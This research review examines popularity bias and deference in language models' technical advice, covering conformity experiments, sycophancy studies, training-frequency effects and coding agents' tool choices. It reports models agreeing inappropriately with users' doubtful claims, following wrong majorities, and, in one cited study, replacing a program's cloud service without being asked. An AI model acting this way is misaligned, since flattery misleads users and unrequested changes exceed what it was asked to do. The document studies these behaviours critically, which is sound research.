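The random guidelines served as a control and showed that extra text alone didn't produce the improvement. The popularity step accounted for about 60% of the gain over the plain prompt for films and books, but only about 20% for CDs, where most of the gain came from describing the user's tastes.

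Recommendations can improve without becoming less popular. In tests with another model, Qwen3.5 4B, the top picks from Li and colleagues' method were on average more popular than those of two rival methods for reducing bias in language models. This was true on all three datasets, though the method's picks covered more of the rarely chosen CDs and books. Li and colleagues don't give these figures for a plain prompt, so it is unclear how much their method reduces the popularity of the recommendations.

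A similar subtraction might work for programming languages. Suppose a model recommends Python in 80% of its answers and Rust in 10% when the prompt doesn't describe the project, but recommends each in 40% when the prompt describes some firmware. The description halves Python's share and quadruples Rust's, so by this measure it strongly favours Rust, even though the two languages are now tied. But the comparison discounts everything behind the model's default, including the practical benefits of a large ecosystem, so it could favour an unsuitable language just because its initial share was low.

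### A controlled test for technical advice

To test the instruction properly, an experimenter would keep the list of languages fixed and pair every version of the instruction with every task. The tasks could be data analysis, firmware for a small chip and a short script for a web page, plus a version with no task. Experienced developers would rate how well each language suits each task before seeing the models' answers.

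The instruction needs separate versions for the three roles of popularity:

| Added sentence | What it tests |
|---|---|
| None | The default answer |
| "Do not consider how long the language's name is." | Placebo: the effect of adding any exclusion |
| "Popularity may count as much as it normally would." | The effect of mentioning popularity |
| "Do not choose a language just because it is the usual choice." | Convention |
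| "Do not treat the number of users as evidence of quality." | Evidence of quality |
| "Assume that all the languages have equally good libraries, hiring and support." | Practical merit |

The sentence that only mentions popularity is included because a model might interpret any mention of it as a sign that the user is tired of hearing about Python, and change its recommendation to please the user.

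The web-page script would be particularly useful for exposing contrarian answers. JavaScript is the usual choice, but browsers also run it directly, so an adviser who ignores convention should still recommend it. A model that switches to Rust for the script, data analysis and firmware alike is probably just avoiding the obvious answer. Switching to Rust for firmware alone wouldn't show this, because Rust can be a good choice for firmware. A model that weighs merits should still recommend Python for data analysis when told to ignore convention, but might reasonably reconsider when told to assume that all languages have equally good libraries.

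Testing six versions of the instruction under four task conditions, with five wordings and 20 runs of each combination, would take 2,400 answers per model. The experimenter should also ask for the program in a separate session, with the same added sentence. This would show whether an instruction that moves the recommendation from Python to Rust also changes the language the model uses when it writes the code.

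## How far do models defer to the user or the majority?

A model that switches to Go after a developer writes "everyone on my team prefers Go" may be responding to social pressure or to a fact about the project, so the switch alone doesn't show deference. The experiments in this section used trivia, reasoning problems, moral questions and invented votes, and none had models choose programming tools. They are therefore better evidence of how models respond to other people's views than of how often those views change technical advice.

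### When should other people's views change the advice?

In 1955, the psychologists Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard distinguished two reasons why people move towards a group's opinion. One is informational influence, in which people treat the others' answers as evidence and may come to believe them. The other is normative influence, in which people go along to gain acceptance or avoid rejection, especially when others can see their answers. Only normative influence is plainly deference, because a rational adviser should sometimes move towards informed opinion.

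Bayes' rule shows how far. Suppose an adviser thinks there is an 80% chance that Rust suits a job better than Go, which is odds of 4 to 1. Several colleagues, each right about such choices 60% of the time, say Go (all figures invented). Each opinion multiplies the odds for Rust by 0.4/0.6:

odds after n opinions = 4 × (0.4 / 0.6)ⁿ

The adviser should be 73% sure of Rust after one colleague's opinion against it, and still recommend it, but should switch after four such opinions, which lower the figure to 44% if the colleagues judged independently. If three of them only repeated the fourth's view, the four count as one opinion, and the adviser should stay with Rust. A single expert who is right 90% of the time would justify a switch.

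Many tests of deference only count how often a model changes its answer after a remark is added to the prompt. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) object in *BASIL* that the remark may contain valid evidence, so the model may be updating rationally. To detect normative influence, which is conformity to social pressure rather than evidence, an experimenter has to vary the social situation while keeping the evidence the same.

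### A vote with no right answer

In *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5.1 and two sizes of Llama 3.1. Each model voted in an imaginary meeting of 20 people on whether to display a banana or an apple in a room. The prompt gave the model a private preference, say for the apple, and reported that a few others had said banana. The researchers varied the description of the social situation and counted how often the model voted with the others. They ran each version 120 times and also swapped the fruits.

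| Change in the prompt | Models that followed the others more |
|---|---|
| Named ballot instead of a secret one | 4 of 6 |
| Vote counts in a performance review, instead of not counting | 5 of 6 |
| Others are regular team-mates, instead of one-time collaborators | 4 of 6 |
| Others have seen the room, instead of not having seen it | 5 of 6 |
| The speaker's earlier proposals won wide support, instead of having no record | 4 of 6 |
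| The speaker's shirt matches a well-supported speaker's, instead of someone else's | 3 of 6 |

The models differed widely. Llama 3.1 70B voted with the others every time in the named ballot, while Llama 3.1 8B responded to none of the first four changes. GPT-5.1 hardly responded to the named ballot but followed the others much more often when the vote would count in a performance review.

The fourth change was meant to test informational influence, since people who have seen the room know more about what would look good in it. The design rules out an informational explanation for the effect of the named ballot, because the others' opinions are the same in both versions and the secrecy of a ballot has no bearing on which fruit looks better. The change of relationship doesn't rule it out as clearly. Regular team-mates will probably have to look at the fruit, unlike one-time collaborators,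 so the wishes of regular team-mates matter more to a good decision. A speaker's record of winning votes is also evidence about what the group likes. Shirt colour isn't such evidence, but its effect was the least consistent, and one model moved in the opposite direction.

Even the ballot result could reflect imitation of how people behave rather than a desire for acceptance, since models learn from text in which people often go along with colleagues who can see their vote. The size of the effect is also uncertain. The ballot comparison uses a single pair of sentences, with no paraphrases reported. Five of the six models ran at or near zero temperature, so the 120 runs were probably nearly identical.

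Bito and colleagues also examined the internal state of Llama 3.1 70B. Up to about the 25th layer, making the vote public shifted that state in a different direction from giving the others more knowledge. They suggest that the two kinds of conformity have different mechanisms, but two sentences about different subjects would probably have different internal effects anyway.

Who will see the reply seems to matter much less when a question has a right answer. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) gave multiple-choice questions to two OpenAI models (GPT-5.6 Luna and Terra) and two Anthropic models (Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5), with prompts that included the user's belief in a wrong answer. The models were told either that the user would see the reply and could respond, or that only an independent grader would see it. The user's belief pulled them towards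 the wrong answer by about the same amount in both cases, and a separate task confirmed that they understood who would see the reply. But the prompts also told the models that only correctness would affect their score, which users of a chat assistant rarely do. A request for the best programming language has no answer key, so it may be closer to the fruit vote than to these questions.

Meaningless group labels provide a cleaner test because they contain no evidence, yet they can change how often a model defers to others. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, showed 12 open-weight models the same wrong answer from seven other participants. Without labels, the models switched to the group's answer in 13.3% of trials. The rate was 16.4% when the prompt put the model and the others in "Group Blue", and 4.2% when it put the others in "Group Green". Most of the difference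 disappeared when the models reasoned step by step, with rates of 6.7% without labels, 8.0% when the others shared the model's group and 4.8% when they didn't.

### Majorities that are right or wrong

Most conformity experiments use questions with right answers and measure how often a group leads the model to a wrong one. *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (Weng, Chen and Wang, 2025) introduces one such test, BenchForm, built from 3,299 multiple-choice reasoning questions. The model answers after six other agents have answered. The conformity rate is the percentage of questions the model got right alone that it gets wrong in the group.

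| Model | Group is wrong, no history | Group is wrong after being right in earlier rounds | Group is right after being wrong in earlier rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 39.7% | 28.4% | 66.1% |
| Llama 3 70B | 14.7% | 44.4% | 69.9% |
| Qwen2 72B | 28.9% | 30.5% | 30.0% |
| GPT-4o | 24.4% | 37.9% | 26.6% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 10.0% | 15.3% | 43.2% |

Llama 3 70B's conformity rate fell from 69.9% to 32.6% when the majority shrank from six agents to three, but this doesn't show that the model resists a smaller group better. Both figures come from the test in the last column, where those agents give the right answer, so the model's errors can't come from agreeing with them. The errors look more like distrust of agents that had been wrong before, though a sensible adviser who distrusted them would keep the answer it had reached alone. In the version with three, the other three agents had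 been right before and now gave a wrong answer, so the group was evenly split. The figure closest to ordinary conformity is 14.7%, Llama 3 70B's rate when a group with no history was unanimously wrong. Even that may include questions the model would have got wrong anyway, since the measure counts every wrong answer and not only the group's.

A group can also correct a model. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026) compared how groups mislead and correct four open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each model answered 2,500 questions, saw six simulated answers, and answered again. The baseline was a divided group, in which three of the six gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one.

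| Group | Right answers that became wrong | Wrong answers that became right |
|---|---|---|
| Divided | 15.6% | 32.7% |
| Unanimously wrong | 62.9% | – |
| Unanimously right | – | 51.5% |

A unanimously wrong group therefore added 47 points of harm, while a unanimously right group added only 19 points of benefit. This comparison exaggerates the asymmetry because the right answer already led in the divided group, with three of the six votes. A unanimously right group gives it three more votes, whereas a unanimously wrong group takes away its three and puts all six behind one mistake. The final rates, 62.9% and 51.5%, are much closer. Qu and colleagues also note that the questions a model got wrong at first were probably harder, and that the simulated peers gave no reasons that might have helped it.

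Models varied widely around the average. Qwen2.5 7B adopted wrong answers 95.5% of the time and right ones 98.2% of the time, so it deferred almost regardless of whether the answer was correct. Gemma 2 9B changed 18.4% of its right answers to wrong ones but only 5.0% of its wrong answers to right ones. When the group was wrong, step-by-step reasoning reduced changes from right answers to wrong ones from 63.9% to 36.5%, but it also made the models less likely to accept corrections, as did asking them to reconsider at the end.

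Newer models also conform to a group, mainly when they already find its answer plausible. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, tested six of them, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. Each model first filled the blank in a sentence 100 times. It then chose between the word it had used most often and another word, 100 times alone and 100 times after seeing that up to ten other participants had all chosen the other word.

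| Word the group chose | Rise in the model's choice of it, with ten others |
|---|---|
| One the model itself wrote in at least 5% of its answers | 49 points |
| One it never wrote, with nearly the same meaning | 30 points |
| One it never wrote, with a partly similar meaning | 24 points |
| One it never wrote, with a very different meaning | 0 points |

In the first row, a single other participant produced a 22-point rise. Going from five participants to ten added less than 3 points. With ten participants, the rise in the same row ranged from 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

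This pattern could arise without social pressure. Evidence that triples the odds of an option raises a 40% chance to 67%, but a 1% chance only to 3%. A model that treated the group's choice as moderate evidence would therefore shift a lot between close rivals but hardly at all towards an implausible option. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou use Deutsch and Gerard's terms only as labels for their two kinds of word. If technical choices work the same way, a remark about what others use could easily change a model's recommendation for a web service from Rust to Go, but would rarely change it to COBOL.

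The popularity cues in these experiments are short lists of other participants' answers, whereas a remark such as "most companies use Go" describes a huge group of people who have never seen the user's project. The effect levels off after five participants, which suggests that a larger crowd might not add much. This is only a guess, because ten people answering the same question are very different from an industry.

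### Experts, friends and other models

In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) asked four models yes-or-no questions and told them how others had answered, for example "I asked 9 domain experts the same question and they all answered NO". The other versions replaced the experts with friends or other language models. The table shows how often the models gave the wrong answer when nine sources had all given it.

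| Questions | Nine experts | Nine other models |
|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 36.5% | 16.0% |
| Multi-step reasoning | 39.0% | 15.5% |
| Moral judgment | 63.9% | 38.7% |

Answers from nine friends influenced the models about as much as answers from nine other models. Without outside answers, the models got 10% to 12% of the comprehension questions wrong. Answers from other models raised that error rate by only about 5 percentage points, while answers from experts raised it by about 25.

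When an expert and another language model disagreed, the tested models seldom changed their original answer. When they did, they moved towards the expert in 81% to 95% of cases, depending on the type of question. When a friend replaced the expert, they moved towards the friend in only 28% to 40% of cases. Soffer and colleagues found that models followed a group of AI assistants to a wrong answer somewhat more often than they followed a group of humans (17.4% against 11.8%). The models seem to have given weight to a source's expertise rather than to whether it was human.

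A rational adviser would trust experts more. Bajaj and Tiganj made the experts right only half the time, but the models could not learn this because each question was a separate prompt. In practice, this trust is a weakness because anyone can label an opinion as an expert's.

Qu and colleagues tested job titles such as "team leader" and "research director" and found a smaller effect. In the divided group, giving one peer a title raised harmful changes from 15.6% to 20.6%. Models also moved about 30 points further towards the titled peers' answer, right or wrong, when five peers had titles instead of one. But the peers without titles always gave the opposite answer, so the votes for the titled peers' answer also rose from one of six to five of six, which could explain the entire increase.

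### Agreement with the user

The usual explanation for sycophancy is that developers tune models on human ratings and people rate agreement highly. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) provided early evidence for this. Shapira and colleagues summarise it as showing that responses that affirm the user get higher ratings both from people and from the preference models trained to predict people's ratings.

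In a new analysis from Meta, *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three large collections of human choices between responses and found only a weak preference for agreeable ones. In Anthropic's collection, people preferred the more agreeable response in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, and it was often largest where the user was right and agreement was appropriate. But when the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable response by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's raters slightly favoured the less agreeable one.

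This weakens the idea that people simply like flattery, but the ratings could still contribute to sycophancy, because a small preference could grow during training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues didn't train a model on the ratings. In a separate experiment, they trained a small Llama model with an automated judge that rewarded values such as supportiveness. The model wrongly agreed with users in 39.9% of cases on average, compared with 36.9% when the judge rewarded the opposite values. They had picked those values because they seemed likely to encourage sycophancy, so the typical difference is probably even smaller.

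Users may not want more agreement than they already get. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), participants slightly disliked a chatbot made more sycophantic than the ordinary version. The paper notes that companies may already have tuned their models to the level of sycophancy people prefer, so the result doesn't mean that people dislike sycophancy in general.

Current models differ widely in how often they defer to the user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues sent 14 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, messages designed to invite agreement with doubtful claims. The models agreed inappropriately in 0.2% to 47.9% of cases. The average was 34.2% when the user seemed closed to disagreement and 14.0% when the user seemed open to it. Placing a short profile of the user just before the question raised the rate by 7 points on average, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude Opus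 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A coding assistant that remembers a user's favourite language uses a similar profile, but the profiles in the study described invented people and the questions were not about tools.

For questions of opinion, where no answer key exists, a researcher can measure how closely the model's confidence follows the user's. Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026), in *Pander Score*, do this by fitting a line for each claim:

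c = α + βv

Here v is how confident the user seems in the claim, c is the confidence the model expresses in it, and β measures deference. If the model is 62% sure that Go is the right choice when the user seems 80% sure, and 50% sure when the user seems 20% sure, then β is 0.12/0.60, or 0.2. If the user's stance has no effect on the model's confidence, β is 0. The score doesn't distinguish between pleasing the user and learning from the user.

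Shapira and colleagues argue that much of what researchers call sycophancy is learning from the user taken too far. In their experiments, models followed a false claim more often when the prompt gave its source a better record of accuracy. Credible outside sources influenced the models far more than the user did, and when a source and the user backed different wrong answers, the models more often sided with the source. But the models followed an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than when it came from a neutral third party. That extra weight looks most like deference, although a user might also know more about the question than a stranger does.

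If this account is right, making a model less sycophantic can also make it harder to correct. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion in 21% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 78%. Half of those suggestions were correct, so these aren't error rates. When the same suggestion came from a credible source, Opus 5 adopted it only 27% of the time and Sonnet 5 98% of the time. Telling models to resist the user's opinion also made them less responsive to reliable sources. Shapira and colleagues switched off 1,000 parameters that supported sycophancy in two small open-weight models, which then also accepted fewer corrections from reliable sources. A model that never defers to the user could give technical advice as unhelpful as one that always defers, because the user is often the only source of facts about the project.

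### "Everyone on my team prefers Go"

Suppose a developer asks a model which language to use for a new internal service. The model recommends Rust over Go because the service has to respond quickly and memory errors would be serious. The developer replies, "Everyone on my team prefers Go."

People often prefer the languages they know, so the developer's reply suggests that the team can probably write Go and may not be able to write Rust. Suppose that a team fluent in both languages would need 12 weeks to build and debug the service in Go and 10 weeks in Rust, and that learning Rust would take another 8 weeks (invented figures). If nobody on the team knows Rust, the service would take 12 weeks in Go and 18 in Rust, so switching to Go is good advice. If everyone knows both, Rust is still two weeks faster, and the preference alone is a much weaker reason to switch, though it has some value because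 people may work better in a language they like.

The word "everyone" and the developer's evident hope for a different answer put pressure on the model, but neither makes Go better suited to the service. The model also shouldn't count a team of eight as eight independent opinions, because its members may all have learned Go from the same colleague.

An experimenter could separate the fact from the pressure by changing the reply:

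| The developer's reply | What it adds |
|---|---|
| "Everyone on my team knows Go, and nobody knows Rust." | The fact, with no stated preference |
| "Everyone on my team knows both equally well but prefers Go." | The preference, with the skills held equal |
| "I was really hoping you'd say Go." | Pressure, with almost no information |
| "Most developers prefer Go." | A popularity cue about people outside the project |

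A model that responds to evidence should switch most often after the first reply and rarely after the third. The fourth might justify a small shift, since a popular language makes hiring easier. A model that switches equally often after all four is responding only to the mention of Go.

The best response to the original remark is probably to ask whether the team knows Rust, or to switch to Go only if the team would have to learn Rust. If the model does switch, its assessment of the two languages is better evidence of deference than the switch itself. It can reasonably recommend Go because the team can start at once. If it now also rates Go above Rust on response time or memory safety, it is deferring, because the developer's remark had nothing to do with either. This check works only when the model's answer includes its assessment, and models' explanations don't always include what influenced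 their answers.

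## How much of the preference comes from training?

When a model names Python in an otherwise empty conversation, there is no user or majority to defer to, so the default must come from training. How often a name appears in pretraining text probably explains a good part of these defaults, and post-training may strengthen them. But nobody has measured how much each contributes, and some recent choices by coding agents don't fit an explanation based on frequency.

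### How frequent text becomes a default

Suppose option i came next in a share p_i of the pretraining passages that begin in a certain way, and the model gives it a probability of q_i. The average penalty, which developers try to minimise in pretraining, is

loss = −Σ_i p_i log q_i

The training loss is smallest when the probability the model gives each option equals that option's frequency in the training text. If 70% of training passages beginning "the best language for data analysis is" continue with "Python", a perfectly trained model gives "Python" a probability of 70%, whether or not the people who wrote those passages were right.

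A model's preference depends on a tool's share in that particular context, which can differ greatly from the tool's overall popularity. Suppose a body of text mentions Python a hundred times as often as Fortran, but most of its passages about weather-model code mention Fortran. A language model trained on that text should favour Fortran for a weather model. A tool that is often paired with a task can therefore become the default for that task, even if it is rare elsewhere. The web-scraping project in the study by Twist and colleagues may be such a case, since all eight models used the Python libraries Requests and BeautifulSoup in every response.

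Text about a tool builds up over the years, so frequency in the training data should favour older tools, and most of the library choices in that study fit this pattern. The models used pandas (2010) in 58% of the benchmark tasks and never used Polars (2020), a similar library that was gaining GitHub stars twice as fast. For a web server, they used Flask (2010) in 88% of responses and FastAPI (2018) in 9%. But for distributed computing, they used Dask (2015) in 52% of responses and Celery (2009) in only 0.4%, although Celery has more stars. Suitability may explain this, since Celery mainly runs background jobs and Dask is built for large computations. It could also explain some of the other choices, because an established library is often safer.

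### Counting names in an open corpus

Most companies don't publish their training text, so outsiders can't count how often a name appears in it. For *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026) avoided this problem by using OLMo, a family of models whose training text is public. They indexed 7.4 trillion tokens and counted the appearances of 2,000 people, places, organisations, artworks and products. Two OLMo models then judged how popular each one was, either by scoring it from 0 to 1,000 or by choosing the more popular of two. The table shows how closely each ranking matched the counts, using Spearman's correlation averaged over the five types of name.

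| Ranking | All names | Rarest names | Most frequent names |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 7B, scores | 0.614 | 0.235 | 0.302 |
| OLMo 7B, comparisons | 0.737 | 0.283 | 0.450 |
| OLMo 32B, scores | 0.753 | 0.243 | 0.358 |
| OLMo 32B, comparisons | 0.795 | 0.308 | 0.509 |
| Wikipedia page views | 0.755 | 0.101 | 0.408 |

The choice of names inflates the first column. For each type, the researchers drew 5,000 names and kept only the 200 rarest and the 200 most frequent. A ranking that put every frequent name above every rare one, but was otherwise random, would reach a correlation of 0.75. The larger model's 0.795 therefore mostly shows that it distinguishes famous names from obscure ones. The correlations within each group are more informative, and are moderate at best. For products, the type closest to software tools, the larger model's comparisons reached 0.481 among the rarest names and 0.434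 among the most frequent.

Mozafari and colleagues also conclude that the models' judgements follow exposure more closely than they follow Wikipedia popularity, but their correlations don't establish this because all of them are with exposure. If exposure correlates at 0.795 with the model's judgements and at 0.755 with page views, the correlation between judgements and page views could be anything from about 0.2 to almost 1.

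Judging popularity is also different from recommending. The prompts asked which name was more popular, and a name's frequency in text is good evidence of its popularity. A model can rank Java as more widely used than Rust and still recommend Rust. So the study shows that OLMo models have learned roughly what is popular, which popularity bias would require, but not that this affects their recommendations. For a more direct test, researchers could use the same open corpus to count how often each language appears alongside each kind of task, then compare the counts with the models' recommendations for those tasks.

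### Can attention amplify a small lead?

If a model only reproduced frequencies, a programming language named in 60% of relevant passages would get about 60% of the recommendations. One possible reason for a larger share is attention, the mechanism in most current language models that sets how much each earlier part of the text affects the next prediction. *LLM Biases* (Han, Hu and Zhang, 2026) analyses attention mathematically in a recommender that predicts a user's next purchase or film from past ones.

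Attention gives each item in the user's history a score and turns the scores into weights with the softmax formula. If all scores are equal, an item that appears twice as often gets twice the total weight. Early in training, though, frequent items are the correct answer more often, so their scores rise faster. The exponential in the formula then turns a lead in score into a multiple of the weight. With a lead of 0.5, for example, an item that is twice as frequent gets 2 × e^0.5, or about 3.3 times the weight. Han, Hu and Zhang prove a lower limit for the extra factor, which is 1.65 in this example. Roughly, it is

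extra factor ≥ exp(lead gained early in training − allowance for later training)

The proof makes the strong assumptions that all items start with identical parameters, the training examples are independent of each other, and later training doesn't fully cancel the early lead. The last assumption comes close to assuming the result, and Han and colleagues say it is difficult to prove in general. They also study a single attention unit in isolation and replace the real training objective with a simpler one. Even with these simplifications, the frequent item clearly gains only when the current prediction is about equally related to both items.

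The result applies only loosely to a chat model. It concerns items that appear often in the history given to the model, and someone who asks for the best programming language provides no such history. The nearest parallel is a coding agent reading a project where most files import React, and in that case favouring React is usually right. The proof shows that this kind of model can amplify frequency, but it does not show that amplification explains Python's lead.

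### When the wrong answers are more popular

Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested whether popularity can draw models away from a correct answer in *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*. They kept the right answer to each factual question fixed and varied the three wrong options, measuring popularity by Wikipedia page views. In their "popular trap", all three wrong options are more popular than the right one. Across families of open-weight models, the correlation between being right and the popularity of the chosen option ranged from −0.76 to −0.95.

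Much of this correlation comes from the test's design. In the trap, the right answer is always the least popular option, so every mistake means choosing something more popular. If the wrong options were more popular than the right ones across the whole set of questions, and not only within each question, a program that guessed at random would get a correlation of −0.75, or a more negative one if many options tied in popularity. Three generations of Llama, Mistral 7B and a preference-tuned version of Mistral all scored −0.87, which suggests that the design largely determines the score.

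The paper's headline figure, that models choose popular wrong answers 66% of the time, has a similar problem. It comes from one model, DeepSeek-V2-Lite, and is meant to count choices from the more popular half of the options. But DeepSeek got 69% of the questions wrong, so the figure covers almost all of its wrong answers. The same is true of the figures for four other models. Someone guessing at random would be wrong 75% of the time.

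Accuracy on the same questions is better evidence. The table uses questions from MuSiQue, a dataset in which each answer requires combining several facts.

| Model | Random wrong options | More popular wrong options | Less popular wrong options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 44.9% | 45.5% | 44.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 41.0% | 42.0% | 41.8% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 31.2% | 31.1% | 30.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 29.3% | 33.6% | 31.0% |
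| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65.1% | 58.7% | 67.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.8% | 55.4% | 64.6% |

Popular wrong options didn't lower the accuracy of the four small models. The two large closed models lost 6 to 7 points when the wrong options were popular and gained about 2 when they were unpopular. OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini lost 5.6 points with popular wrong options. These losses are the study's best evidence that popularity attracts models to wrong answers, but they are much smaller than one would expect from the correlations. The popular and unpopular options may have differed in other ways, though the researchers found only a weak relation between popularity and plausibility.

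Abdallah and colleagues also report that 29% of the mistakes models made when the wrong options were popular were on questions the same model got right when the wrong options were unpopular. They take this as proof that the models knew the answers. But the four small models were about equally accurate in both conditions, so each must have missed roughly as many questions only when the wrong options were unpopular. Swapping the wrong options seems to change many answers regardless of which set is more popular.

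Their remedy, PopDebias, lowers the probability of popular options:

new score_i = p_i × (1 − b × popularity_i / highest popularity)

Here p_i is the model's probability for option i, and b is an estimate of how strongly popularity is biasing that particular answer. The rule for estimating b comes from a small set of questions with known answers. In the trap, the method raised accuracy by an average of 27.6 points across eight models, while asking the models to reason step by step or warning them about the bias raised it by at most 4 points. The trap isn't a hard test for the method, because always choosing the least popular option would score 100% there. The 2.2-point gain when the right answer was the most popular option is more encouraging, since a crude penalty on popularity would have lowered accuracy. A request for the best programming language has no known answers from which to estimate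 b.

### What post-training may add

Twist and colleagues doubt that the amount of Python code on GitHub can explain how often the models they tested used the language. Python did not have the most contributors there until 2024, so training on an even sample of GitHub's history should produce more variety than 90–97% Python. They suggest that model developers either over-represent Python in the training text or encourage its use in post-training.

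The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a model's probabilities depend on the context. Large Java projects may fill more of GitHub, while short exercises described in plain English, like the ones in that test, may mostly have Python solutions. But the suggestion about post-training is plausible, and a standard result shows how post-training could strengthen a default. Developers often reward good answers while penalising the model for moving far from its pretrained probabilities. The best compromise between the two is

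new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose Python starts at 60% and gets a reward only 0.2 higher than its rivals, with β at 0.1 (invented figures). Its probability rises to about 92%. A slight preference among the people who rate answers could therefore turn a common recommendation into a nearly universal one.

Raters might find a familiar recommendation more convincing or Python code easier to check, but nobody seems to have measured whether they have such a preference when judging technical advice.

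Developers also train models on programming exercises and reward solutions that pass automatic tests, which could have a similar effect. Twist and colleagues note that the benchmarks used to evaluate models' code tend to favour popular languages such as Python and Java. If the training exercises do too, models get most of their practice and reward in those languages. Even a model that could choose which language to use would learn to prefer Python if its Python solutions passed more often than its Rust ones. This is also conjecture, because companies rarely publish what their exercises contain.

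To separate the effects of pretraining and post-training, researchers could ask the same model for recommendations before and after post-training. Abdallah and colleagues compared Mistral 7B with its preference-tuned version, but the correlation they used depends too much on the design to detect a difference. An open model family such as OLMo would suit this comparison well because researchers could also check each recommendation against the frequencies in the training text.

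### Do models share the same defaults?

If most developers train on similar text and exercises, their models should have similar defaults. They do on short programming problems, and Twist and colleagues think shared GitHub code and Python-centred benchmarks are the likely cause. The similarity is weaker for the five projects the researchers considered a poor fit for Python. For one of these, a web server, five of the eight models mostly used JavaScript and two used Python, while Llama 3.2 3B wrote Go every time. Across all five projects, two randomly chosen models had the same most-used language only about half the time.

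When several models all recommend Python to a developer, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because they may share a habit of recommending Python as well as a judgement that it suits the task. Disagreement tells the developer more, since it probably means that the choice is open or that at least one model is relying on a poor default.

### Newer models that write their own tools

If models simply repeated frequent names, the best-known tools should keep winning. Amplifying's *What Fable Actually Chooses*, published in July 2026, suggests that they don't. It repeated the company's earlier Claude Code experiment with two newer Anthropic models, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, using the same prompts and projects. The share of picks in which the agent wrote its own code instead of adopting a tool nearly doubled:

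| Category | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All picks | 11.0% | 11.8% | 13.7% | 20.5% | 21.4% |
| Caching | 0% | 27% | 33% | 46% | 57% |
| Error tracking and monitoring | 12% | 24% | 32% | 35% | 42% |
| Authentication | 52% | 50% | 42% | 50% | 64% |
| Feature flags | 66% | 64% | 78% | 75% | 71% |

The increase is large for caching and monitoring but smaller for feature flags (switches that turn parts of a program on and off), because the agent already wrote most of those itself.

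Fable 5 could name the established tools that it passed over. It mentioned LaunchDarkly, a feature-flag service, in 38% of its answers about feature flags and SendGrid, an email service, in 55% of its answers about email, but never made either its first choice. All 16 of its custom caches came with a note naming Redis as the tool to switch to later. In one note, Fable 5 explained that an in-memory cache is enough for a single-process program. Opus 4.8 passed over established tools less consistently, picking LaunchDarkly in three of nine answers to a prompt asking for a feature-flag service.

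Training text contains a great many handwritten caches, but their frequency alone can't explain why the newer models write their own, because Sonnet 4.5 presumably learned from much of the same code and never did. The newer models' training data runs to January 2026 instead of August 2025, and Anthropic will also have changed its post-training. The newer models are also more capable, which makes writing a tool from scratch more practical. Amplifying ran the older models in February and Opus 4.8 in June, so the Claude Code software may have changed as well. Amplifying attributes the shift to the new generation of models because Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 gave such similar results. That is reasonable, but a generation combines all these changes and the experiment can't separate them.

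Amplifying also compared the two newer models on 248 shared prompts. They agreed on whether to adopt a tool in 95% of cases and on the exact choice in 80%. The company concludes from this gap that training data doesn't determine a model's preference between brands, so vendors can still win that preference with better documentation and easier setup. Amplifying sells this kind of advice. But two models that make the same exact choice necessarily agree on whether to adopt a tool, so the first figure can't be lower than the second. Models with the same cutoff date may also differ in training data and post-training.

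### Do models favour particular providers?

Market share is also a poor guide to which cloud services models use. In *The Invisible Hand*, Zhang and colleagues compared the code that seven models wrote for cloud hosting with a 2024 report on market shares. Amazon had 32% of the market and appeared in over 30% of the code. Microsoft's Azure, with 23% of the market, appeared in only 2%.

This gap counts against the idea that models reproduce market shares, but less clearly against the idea that the preference comes from training text. Azure's customers may, for example, keep more of their code private or write fewer public tutorials. Zhang and colleagues couldn't inspect the training data, so they can't say whether the gap arose there or in post-training.

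A company's training might also favour its own services. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash preferred Google's services in eight of the 15 kinds of task for which Google, Amazon and Microsoft all offer them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Google may have included good examples of its own services in the training text, deliberately or not. But Meta's Llama 3.1 405B also preferred Google to Amazon, and Meta has no obvious reason to promote Google, so Gemini's preference is only weak evidence of favouritism.

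The models sometimes applied their preferences to existing code. Zhang and colleagues gave them programs that already used a particular service and asked them to fix, extend or translate the code. In 2% of more than 570,000 responses, the model replaced the service with another provider's without being asked. The models most often removed Microsoft services and most often added Google ones. Some replacements were probably necessary, because many happened while translating Python into Java, where the original library may not exist. In a separate test, 87% of human participants didn't notice an unnecessary replacement and accepted the code.

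### Could model output reinforce the defaults?

Models write a growing share of public code, which developers use to train later models. Twist and colleagues worry that this could create a feedback loop, in which models use Python because it is common and thereby make it more common. No study covered here has measured such a loop for programming tools.

A second proof by Han and colleagues seems to support the worry. They show that when a model repeatedly retrains on a mixture of people's fresh choices and its own, the choices become more concentrated over time, meaning that two randomly drawn choices are more likely to be the same.

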